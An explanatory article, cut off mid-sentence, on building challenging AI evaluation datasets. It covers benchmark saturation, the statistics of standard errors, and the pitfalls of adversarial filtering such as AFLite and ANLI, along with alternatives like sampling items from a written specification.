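# Building challenging AI evaluation datasets without adversarial collection

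## What a test set for AI must do, and why hard items run short

An evaluation dataset is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Developers compare models on such sets, and companies and governments use the results when deciding which models to deploy and how to regulate them. A set can rank systems only while their scores differ by more than chance, and language models have improved so fast that many sets become unable to rank them within two years. One way to keep a set hard is adversarial collection, in which builders keep only the items that one or more chosen models get wrong, or ask people to write items that fool a model. Builders who avoid that method can define a subject and sample from it, pay experts to write questions, or have experts guide less specialised writers. They must then check the answers and decide how many items they need.

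### A benchmark that no longer ranks

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and the Diamond subset contains the questions that expert validators answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts did. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 95.45%. Sixteen other models scored 92.42% or more, so the top seventeen were within six questions of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed fourth, five places above Claude Fable 5.1, which costs about thirteen times as much per token. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and does not run it on new releases.

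Scores on other tests make it hard to believe that the seventeen models are about equally good at science. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, gives scores for five models on both GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of scientific work at a computer's command line. Their scores range from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 21.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tie at 93.7% on GPQA Diamond but score 52.6% and 30.0% on Terminal-Bench Science. The comparison cannot show which model knows more science, because the two benchmarks measure different abilities and a vendor chose what to put in the table. It does show that near-equal scores on GPQA Diamond can hide large differences in closely related work.

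How much of a six-question spread could be luck? Let p be the chance that a system correctly answers a question of this kind. A single answer, scored 1 or 0, then has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent questions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited questions of the same kind would give:

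SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.95 and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a score of 95% is compatible with anything from about 92% to 98%, which takes in the whole group of seventeen. For the gap between two models the variances add. First and seventeenth place stand 3.0 points apart with a standard error of 2.4 points, a ratio of about 1.3 where convention asks for 1.96. (A comparison question by question would usually be somewhat sharper, because both models answered the same questions.)

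These methods don't require advanced statistics, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains them for people who run language model evaluations. Few benchmark papers use them. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of the evaluation literature, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

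### The terms, applied to a test of legal reasoning

Suppose a bar association wants to know how well AI systems reason about law, and writes a test of 200 questions. An *item* is one question or task together with the means of scoring it. One item might consist of a paragraph about a tenant who stops paying rent because the heating has failed, four possible rulings, and an answer key that records which ruling counts as correct. The *benchmark* is the 200 items plus a metric, here the percentage of correct rulings. The *construct* is the ability the association wants to measure, applying legal rules to facts, which nobody can observe directly.

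*Validity* is how well the evidence supports a claim based on a score. If the correct ruling is nearly always the longest of the four, a system can score 90% by comparing lengths, so its score doesn't support the claim that it reasons well about law, even though every answer was graded properly. *Reliability* is how consistent scores would be if the association drew new items, ran the systems again or changed the judges. The standard error measures only the variation from drawing new items.

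Whether that variation matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over a broader population of similar questions. If the association only wants to know how a system did on these 200 items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty. A lawyer who wants to know how the system will do on the next client's lease needs its accuracy over the broader population, and the standard error applies to that figure.

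*Coverage* is how much of the intended subject matter the items represent, and in what proportions. A test with 150 items on contracts and none on criminal procedure covers law badly, even if its scores are stable. Items also differ in difficulty. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each system's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

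A benchmark reaches *saturation* when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both that the top models are statistically alike and that their scores approach the highest level any model has reached in practice. They use the term stagnation when only the first condition holds. If the five best systems all scored around 40% on the legal test, the test would be stagnant, perhaps because its items are noisy or because the models share a weakness, and a better model could make it informative again. No particular score marks saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that it depends on which models one compares, when, and under what protocol.

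Akhtar and colleagues also built an index of saturation and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap, so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends on a debatable adjustment. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of test items, n, with its square root in the standard error, which makes every score look noisier than it is. On the Vals AI figures, GPQA Diamond gets an index of 0.97 ("very high") with the adjustment and 0.64 ("moderate") without it. In their own check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class when they used plain n, but the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation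 of 0.92), so the ordering deserves more trust than the count of 29.

A benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently. The link with number of items is partly due to how the saturation index is calculated, since its formula includes that number. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

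### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl (2021) started the debate over how to build hard test sets without adversarial collection with *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*. Natural language understanding had already run short of hard test items. Systems had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. When the organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers for harder tasks in 2019, they had to reject most submissions because the language model BERT already did as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. BERT had clear room to improve on eight tasks, but by 2021 systems had saturated those too. Researchers could still write simple test cases that the same systems failed.

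The DynaBench team, which built a benchmark platform, concluded that annotators should write items to fool a reference model. Bowman and Dahl agreed that benchmarks needed to improve but rejected this solution. They wrote that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark", and instead proposed four criteria that benchmarks should meet.

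The first is validity. If one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the underlying task. Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple test for validity, but they named minimum conditions. The items should reflect the full range of language in the chosen domain and plausibly test every behaviour the task calls for. They should also be free enough of giveaway patterns that no system can reach near-human scores without showing those behaviours. An improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain.

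The second requirement is reliable annotation, which means the answer key should be right. Bowman and Dahl distinguish between careless mislabelling, vague instructions that leave an item with no clear answer, and legitimate disagreement between competent readers. Their example of legitimate disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say it doesn't, though some regulators have argued that it does. Such cases are common in law, where two good lawyers may differ on what counts as reasonable notice. This kind of disagreement can also inflate scores, because a model trained on many labelled examples learns to predict the majority answer, while each human in the comparison gives their own opinion. The model can then look superhuman without understanding the items any better.

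Third, a benchmark needs statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. It should be large and hard enough to show any difference between two models that matters in practice.

The fourth criterion is that a benchmark should favour the model without harmful social biases when two models are otherwise equal. Many benchmarks favour the biased model instead, because ordinary text contains stereotypes and a model that relies on them will often guess right. In a legal test drawn from old case reports, a system might gain points by assuming that the judge is a man. No list of biases will satisfy everyone, so Bowman and Dahl suggest that experts build separate test sets, each aimed at one kind of bias, to run beside the main benchmark. They concede that this depends on people reporting the results. SuperGLUE required users to run a gender-bias test before they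 could see their other scores, but most papers left out the result.

### Four sources of items

Bowman and Dahl then asked where items that meet the validity criterion could come from, and found no source that supplies them easily.

Naturally occurring text, such as the questions people type into a search engine, is the least likely to be skewed by the dataset builders' choices. But it rarely isolates the skill being tested, and users ask a product only what they believe it can handle.

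Experts can write precise items, and small expert-built sets have defined new tasks. Bowman and Dahl worried that researchers who write the test for their own field's systems will favour the phenomena they already study. Such a test would be better for diagnosing known weaknesses than for measuring performance broadly.

Crowdworkers, paid non-experts who follow simple guidelines, cost less than experts and do not share their preoccupations. Under standard practice, they write many repetitive and easy items.

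Adversarial filtering takes items from any of these sources and keeps only those that a chosen model gets wrong. This guarantees that the remaining items are hard for that model, but it may remove all the items testing certain skills that the task requires and the model has already mastered.

Bowman and Dahl put most of their hope in better crowdsourcing with some expert help, reasoning that most annotation in their field required only fluency in the language. That premise still fits everyday reading comprehension, the subject of their paper, but a fluent speaker with no special training now has little chance of writing a science question that a model scoring 95% on GPQA Diamond would get wrong.

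### Hard and small, or easy and very large

An item that every leading system answers correctly does nothing to rank them. Imagine that the legal test has 1,000 items, of which 900 are easy for both of two systems, and that on the other 100 one system gets 60 right and the other 70. On the 100 hard items alone the gap is 10 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. On all 1,000 the scores are 96% and 97%, and the gap is about 1.2 standard errors. The 900 easy items cost money to write and check and bring the association no nearer to knowing which system is better. (They still carry information about what the systems can do, so dropping them changes what the score means.)

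Bowman and Dahl argue that detecting progress takes many more test items as scores approach the maximum. On a set that is hard for current systems, a few thousand items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% also removes one in twenty of the remaining errors, but they estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as many items. The standard-error formula gives a smaller increase, about twelve times as many, because p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, also shrinks as scores approach the maximum. The hundredfold figure holds if the two systems being compared disagree on as large a share of items at 98% as at 80%. Bowman and Dahl's optimistic estimate is that a set of 500,000 simple language items with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

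A very small test set can still distinguish between models if its problems are hard enough. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, has 43 research-level mathematics problems. Two are public, so scores are based on the other 41, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% and Claude Opus 5 scores 73.2%, a gap of more than three standard errors. The same two models differ by 2.3 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which is about one standard error.

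Such items take experts a long time to write, and they do not stay hard. The QbitAI reporter henry (2026) recounts in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that most Tier 4 problem writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks researching a problem. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later Astra missed one problem in 41, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Errors also mattered more because the tier was so small. In June 2026 Epoch AI had to correct twelve of the original fifty problems and remove seven.

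Epoch AI has since turned to questions that no human had answered. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue of Erdős problems, picked them for their significance and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, so for now the benchmark cannot rank those four any better than GPQA Diamond can.

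Epoch AI has no answer key for its 68 Erdős problems, so it accepts only proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A model may therefore find a proof but fail the item because it cannot write the proof in Lean. One earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages as ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI also warns against treating the 68 problems as a sample of all fields of mathematics, since Erdős was interested in only some of them.

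## Deciding whether to select items that models fail

Epoch AI's problem writers spent weeks on a single item. Adversarial collection is meant to produce a hard test with much less work by keeping only the items that a model, called the adversary model, fails.

### Filtering finished items with AFLite

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) and a dataset of commonsense puzzles, also called WinoGrande. In each puzzle, a system picks one of two nouns to fill a blank, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the _ is too big". Crowdworkers had written 53,000 puzzles, and AFLite was meant to remove those that gave away the answer through patterns of wording.

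The builders first fine-tune a language model on a small share of the items (6,000 for WinoGrande) and then discard that share. The tuned model converts each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Next the builders split the items at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part to guess answers from the embeddings alone, and let it guess the answers in the other part. They repeat this over many random splits. Each item then has a predictability score:

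predictability = correct guesses on the item / all guesses on the item

In each round, the builders delete the most predictable items above a threshold, up to a fixed number, and then repeat the process on the rest. They stop when few items exceed the threshold or the set has shrunk to a target size. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), the WinoGrande team set the threshold at 75% and ended with 12,282 items, about a quarter of the 47,000 that entered the filter.

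If the correct ruling in the bar association's legal test were usually the longest, a linear classifier could probably pick up the pattern. AFLite would then delete many of the items that fit it, even if nobody had noticed the pattern. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) bases its case for AFLite on this advantage, because researchers who remove giveaways by hand can remove only those they recognise.

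One test of AFLite used SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the system decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Filtering the dataset lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, then a leading language model, from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training RoBERTa on a random subset as small as the filtered one lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, so a shortage of training data explains little of the drop. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so AFLite had evidently removed many items whose hypothesis gave away the answer.

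Filtering the training data also helped models on other tests. HANS tests whether models rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. On one of its three kinds of item, RoBERTa scored 46.3% after training on filtered data and 28.2% after training on the full data. Its average score also rose on the other two kinds. But filtering SNLI also lowered human accuracy, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues conceded that AFLite may delete genuinely easy items along with those that contain giveaways.

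### Writing items against a live model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected new items instead of filtering old ones. Their dataset, ANLI, uses the same three-way task as SNLI but with longer passages. A crowdworker received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The adversary model answered immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model was wrong, the worker explained why it had probably failed. Two other people then checked the item, a third broke ties, and the team discarded items still in dispute.

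One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered that the passage neither implied nor contradicted it.

Only confirmed failures entered the test sets. After each round, the team trained a stronger adversary, partly on the new data. The first round used BERT as the adversary, and the second and third used groups of RoBERTa models. The average time to produce a confirmed failure rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 seconds in the second.

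Nie and colleagues argued that any fixed benchmark eventually becomes too easy, whereas builders can repeat a collection procedure against whatever model is current. They also expected human writers to expose weaknesses that ordinary test items miss. They found that training RoBERTa on ANLI improved its results on other datasets. It set a record on SNLI and slightly beat its published score on MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more genres of text.

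The checkers were essential because they did not confirm nearly half of the apparent model failures. Across the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of items, but checkers confirmed a model failure on only 9.5%. A linguist who reviewed 500 checked items from each round flagged just 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

### Rankings that depend on the adversary

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied what these methods do to a test set when the training data is unchanged. They modified AFLite to train its classifiers only on training items and then remove the predictable items from the evaluation set. They ran it with 18 adversary models on SNLI, MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Then they tested all 18 models on every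 filtered set and averaged the results over repeated runs.

Stronger adversaries produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest adversary, a version of the language model DeBERTa, filtered it. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. The strongest adversaries severely disrupted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI. On the two commonsense sets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

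Phang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the scrambled rankings. Adversarial filtering may produce sets that are unreliable for comparing models, or any set this hard may scramble the rankings, because models close to chance are mostly guessing and a few lucky answers reorder them. Arithmetic supports the second explanation for MNLI and SNLI, where the scores fell between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart. On a filtered set of, say, 1,000 items, the gap between two models near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neighbouring models would often swap places by luck.

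They also found that when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model dropped several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose. Noise does not explain this pattern, because it would have moved models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down.

Both readings lead to the same advice for a builder, since a dataset that ranks models by luck is no more useful than one that ranks them unfairly. The remedies differ, though, because easier items or many more of them would fix the noise but still penalize models related to the adversary.

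The filter also favoured items on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MNLI, and at least three had to agree for it to be included. The items that AFLite deleted in its first round had high agreement regardless of the adversary. The items it kept had lower agreement when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They point out that disputed items can be useful if systems have to predict how people's opinions are split, but scoring against a single majority label discards that information.

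Phang and colleagues' evidence on ANLI and a similar set of adversarially written questions supports the same conclusion but is more limited, because few such sets exist. In 2021 they concluded that adversarial construction could still be viable with care. By the time they presented the work at a workshop (Phang et al., 2022), they had added a third method, which alters the wording of existing items, and found the same instability. They advised researchers to "tread carefully".

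All 18 models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. More recent evidence on noise comes from *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), which compared copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in the random seed used in training. After adjustment for difficulty, scores on HellaSwag, an adversarially filtered set of sentence completions, varied about three times as much as scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A plausible cause is that HellaSwag's wrong options were selected to look right to weak models, so a tiny change in a model's probabilities can change its answer. Nobody has published the same comparison for frontier models, and doing it would require training several copies of one.

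### Mastered skills and different mistakes

Bowman and Dahl's main objection was that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the adversary has mastered them. Suppose the legal test has 500 items on contracts and 500 on criminal procedure, and the adversary solves 98% of the contract items and 60% of the others. If the association keeps only the items that the adversary fails, it keeps 10 on contracts and 200 on criminal procedure. The test is now 95% criminal procedure, and a system could know almost nothing about contracts and still score well.

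The filtered test also reverses the ranking. A scores zero because the association chose items that A fails. B, the weaker system on the full test, scores about 69% if its mistakes are unrelated to A's.

ANLI shows the same reversal. On MNLI, the RoBERTa models used as second-round adversaries scored 90.9%, compared with 86.3% for a BERT model trained on nearly the same data. On the second-round test set, RoBERTa scored 19.3% and BERT 32.6%. BERT did no better than guessing but still beat the stronger model by 13 points. Third-round scores were similar, at 20.4% for RoBERTa and 33.4% for BERT. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have different weaknesses. That is useful to know about RoBERTa, but someone using these scores to choose between the two models would have picked the weaker one.

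Filtering WinoGrande with AFLite separated many items that had been written in pairs, or twins. Replacing "big" with "small" in the trophy sentence, for instance, changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a system that reacts only to the surrounding words gets one of the two wrong. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), slightly more than half of the items that survived the filter had lost their twin, and many no longer met the criteria for a Winograd schema.

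Constant failure is a poor criterion even for measuring difficulty. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* that items a model passes about half the time best locate its ability, since an item it always fails shows only that its ability is below the item's difficulty.

### How wrong answer keys accumulate

A model fails an item either because its answer is wrong or because the answer key is wrong. Selecting items only because models fail them doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it keeps almost all the items with wrong answer keys.

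Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and the adversary model solves 90% of the 950 sound items. It fails the other 95. Its answers to the 50 faulty items are also marked wrong, assuming none happens to match the key. If the builder keeps only the 145 items that the model failed, the error rate rises from 5% to 34%, even though the number of faulty items is still 50.

In general, if e is the share of wrong keys before filtering and a is the adversary's accuracy on sound items, the share of wrong keys afterwards is

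e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − a) )

The problem grows as the adversary improves, because a better model leaves fewer sound items behind.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Items kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 69 | 72% |

With the 90% adversary, a perfect system would score 66% on the filtered set because the answer key is wrong on 50 items, while a system that had memorised the key would score 100%. Readers would conclude that the perfect system still needed much improvement.

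Real label errors do not always survive filtering. In an experiment with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels, and AFLite deleted most of the flipped points, presumably because a planted cue still predicted the recorded label. AFLite can remove errors that follow a learnable pattern, but accidental labeling mistakes follow no such pattern.

The remedy is to check the items after filtering, as Nie and colleagues did. In the example, someone would have to review 145 items and discard 50. The remaining 95 would have correct answer keys, but a score near 50% on that many items has a standard error of about five percentage points. Builders who start from expert questions have the same problem. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, and outsiders later audited its answer key.

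### One adversary or seven

Two studies from 2026 tested whether selection against some models carries over to others, and they seem to disagree.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, wanted to remove items that a system can answer without seeing the question. The dataset was UA-JudgeExam, which has 11,990 four-option questions from the official exam for Ukrainian appeal judges. One item asks which acts a child under 14 may perform alone, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first sounds like a statute, so anyone who knows the civil code has a good chance of picking it from the options alone.

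His filter showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, each item's options without the question, in eight random orders. It rejected an item if Haiku picked the keyed answer at least five times, which would happen by guessing on 2.7% of items. Without the question, Haiku picked the keyed answer 38.3% of the time on the whole bank and 20.4% of the time on the 8,128 items the filter kept, below the 25% expected from guessing.

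OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the surviving items correctly with the question hidden. Some of that could have come from favouring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, picked option A on 92% of the items, which accounts for nearly all of its 29.2% score. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score each model would get from its position preference alone. This left GPT-5.6 with an advantage of 26.5 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0. Two other models had advantages of 10.5 and 8.1 points, and the remaining fourteen had at most 3.1. He also checked whether the strong models had memorised the exam, which has been public since 2024, and found no evidence that memorisation explained the result.

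So the filter worked for most models but not for the strongest. It did remove the worst items, since GPT-5.6 had correctly answered 78.9% of a sample of the rejected items without seeing the question. But it didn't make the exam hard, as GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the remaining items when it could see the question.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, used seven models instead of one. From 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan, they kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. To check whether this selection was unfair to those seven models, they repeated it with six of them and tested the one left out. In the six such trials they report, four mid-ranked models scored within three points of the average for the models used for selection. The two strongest scored 5.1 and 20.7 points above that average, as their lead on the full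 set would suggest. The ranking matched the one on the full set, except that two models separated by 0.2 points swapped places.

Being on the selection panel still lowered a model's score. When the panel consisted of the other six models, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.9% on 1,505 questions. Including it in the panel added 191 questions that only it had failed, and its score fell to 46.9% on 1,696. Mistral Large had only 17 such questions and lost 0.8 points. The penalty depends on how many questions a model fails that every other panel member answers correctly, and it can hide small differences between models. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not on the panel, trailed the panel member gemma-4-31B by 1.9 points on the full set but tied with it on the selected set. When gemma-4-31B was left out of the panel, it scored 2.3 points higher.

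The two filters differ in how much they depend on any one model. UA-JudgeExam selected items using Haiku's results alone. OpenTWBench removed an item only if all seven models solved it, so the removed items could not have helped to rank those models. OpenTWBench's filter also concentrates errors less, because it kept 64% of the items. If a filter kept 64% of the 1,000 items in the earlier example, including all 50 with wrong keys, the error rate would rise from 5% to about 8%, rather than 34%.

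The studies also tested different things. Ovcharov tested whether a flaw had disappeared for every model, and one strong model was enough to show that it hadn't. Huang and colleagues tested whether models kept their ranking, which can happen even when all the scores rise. The two studies' results agree on what happens when stronger models arrive. When Huang and colleagues froze the panel on 24 August 2026, its seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected questions. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on their public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%.

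WinoGrande lasted longer, but models eventually scored close to people on it too. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that models scored 79.1% and people 94% when WinoGrande was released. By early 2022, a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* attributes this score to something other than progress in commonsense reasoning, even though filtering was meant to prevent such gains.

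A builder who still wants to filter should therefore use a panel of models and drop only the items that every model in it solves. Ovcharov recommends models from several vendors, although this leaves fewer items. Phang and colleagues also suggested combining adversaries, but warned that disputed items would still accumulate, because filtering with any adversary they tried kept a disproportionate share of them. They advise against using the adversary's own score to show how hard a set is. Huang and colleagues publish the panel, the date and the difficulty of each item, so that others can repeat the selection with newer models.

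### Where collecting failures still helps

Most of these objections concern ranking, so they have less force when the aim is to find out what a particular model gets wrong. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled ANLI's three development sets by hand according to the kind of inference each item requires, so that researchers could see which kinds each model gets wrong. In the earlier samples that Nie and colleagues annotated, more than 30% of the items that fooled the first two adversaries involved numbers or dates. The share was much lower in the third round, while items that depended on wordplay or vocabulary became more common. A developer can act on that information even if the set is useless for comparing vendors.

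Reviewing the items a model fails is also a quick way to find mistakes in an answer key. In the example with 1,000 items, a reviewer who read only the 145 failures would find all 50 errors. The builder could then correct them and keep the whole set, including the items the model had solved.

Competitions are another use, provided that people answer the questions too. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, count an item as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely to answer it correctly than skilled models are. Their measure, AdvScore, starts from item response theory. A person or model with skill β answers an item of difficulty θ correctly with probability

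p = σ( γ(β − θ) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and γ, the item's discrimination, is how sharply that probability rises with skill. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two defensible answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi, so skill barely helps and γ is near zero. A hard but clear question has a high γ. A plain success rate could be the same for both.

For each item, let μ be the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do. Then

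AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here δ measures how much the estimated chances of success vary among the most expert people, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity. κ is higher for items that better separate stronger from weaker participants. An item that no one answers correctly scores close to zero, however many models fail it. This gives some protection against wrong answer keys, because experts are also marked wrong on those items.

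They used the measure to reward question writers in a competition, had an editor filter the results, and then held tournaments between models and eight teams of trivia experts. The resulting set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, compared with 0.13 for TrickMe, an older adversarial set. Two others, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, so models now did better on them than people did. Bamboogle relies on two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the second-largest US state, and its score had turned negative by 2022.

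AdvQA leads the comparison partly because its writers were competing for a high AdvScore. The newest models compared date from 2024. AdvScore also depends on finding people who can beat the models. Trivia teams could still do that at the time, but for graduate-level science, a builder would have to recruit specialists and pay them to take the test.

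## Defining the subject matter and sampling items from it

The main alternative to choosing items that models fail is to write a specification of what the test should cover before any model has answered a question, then draw items to match it. The resulting test is about as hard as its subject. If current models fail a tenth of the questions in a field, they will fail about a tenth of the questions in a fair sample, which may be too few to compare systems on.

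A specification sets out the claim that scores should support, the construct and its parts, what the test leaves out, and the number of items for each part. The bar association's original aim, to find out how well AI systems reason about law, is too vague for a specification. Law includes subjects as different as tax treaties and parking fines, so nobody could say whether 200 questions represented all of it. Suppose the association also runs a free telephone advice line and wants to know whether an AI system could answer some of the calls. It could aim to support the narrower claim that a system scoring 80% on the test would correctly answer about 80% of the questions callers ask in a year. The association has those questions in its call log, so it can check whether the test items represent them.

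### Filling in the specification

*Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design*, or ECBD (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), adapts a procedure from educational testing and treats a benchmark as a way of gathering evidence about a capability. The builder first writes down the benchmark's intended use, then works through five modules: capability, content, adaptation, assembly and evidence. In each module, the builder describes a choice, justifies it, and supports the justification with research or data. The procedure fits on a worksheet of 20 questions.

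The advice line evaluation is meant to help the association's managers decide which calls, if any, an AI system should take. This affects the design, because managers who might hand over only the housing calls need a separate housing score.

The capability module defines the construct. The association might split "applying legal rules to a caller's facts" into two skills: recognising which rule governs the problem and working out the result under that rule. It might then plan half of the items for each skill. To support the split, it could interview advisers or read past complaints to see whether bad advice tends to go wrong at one of these two steps.

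It would also list its exclusions here, such as drafting letters, appearing in court, and calls in which the adviser has to ask a follow-up question. Excluding those calls limits the claim most, because a system could score 95% on complete questions and still fail callers who leave out the fact that decides their case.

In the content module, the builder describes the pool of possible items and explains how each one brings out the intended skill. The association could take its pool from the call log, remove the names, and ask lawyers outside the project which skill each item tests. Items often fail to test what they were meant to. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier audit of benchmarks for detecting stereotyping, which found an item that stated only that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. A model may prefer this sentence to an altered version because it knows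 geography, not because it stereotypes.

The adaptation module covers how the builder presents items to each system, including the instructions, any worked examples, and whether the system may look up statutes. Some models respond badly to particular prompt formats, so a poor choice can lower a score for reasons unrelated to law. The assembly module covers which items to use from the pool and whether they provide enough evidence about every skill. The evidence module covers how to score each response and combine the scores.

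Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to three existing benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions from real users), SuperGLUE, and HELM (a large collection of tests for language models). SuperGLUE's builders treated skills such as causal reasoning as parts of general language understanding without explaining the connection. HELM's builders reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without justifying this use, which BoolQ wasn't designed for. They also used at most 1,000 items from each dataset without saying how they picked them. Liu and colleagues found little evidence in any of the three papers that the design choices worked as intended.

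The reviewers read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may have missed reasoning recorded elsewhere. They applied the worksheet to finished benchmarks, which shows that it can expose unexplained choices but not that it helps builders make better tests. They warn that people may treat the worksheet as a checklist, and that gathering the supporting evidence can be slow and expensive.

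### How builders choose items in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review that found so few benchmarks with uncertainty estimates, also recorded how builders defined their subjects and chose their items. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

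Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured. But the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, because the thing measured, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of all the papers therefore gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Dataset builders cannot settle these disputes, but they can state which meaning their test uses and what it excludes. Bean and colleagues suggest that stating exclusions can help, for instance that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning.

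They also sorted the papers by how the builders picked items. Many builders combined methods, so the third column adds up to more than 100%.

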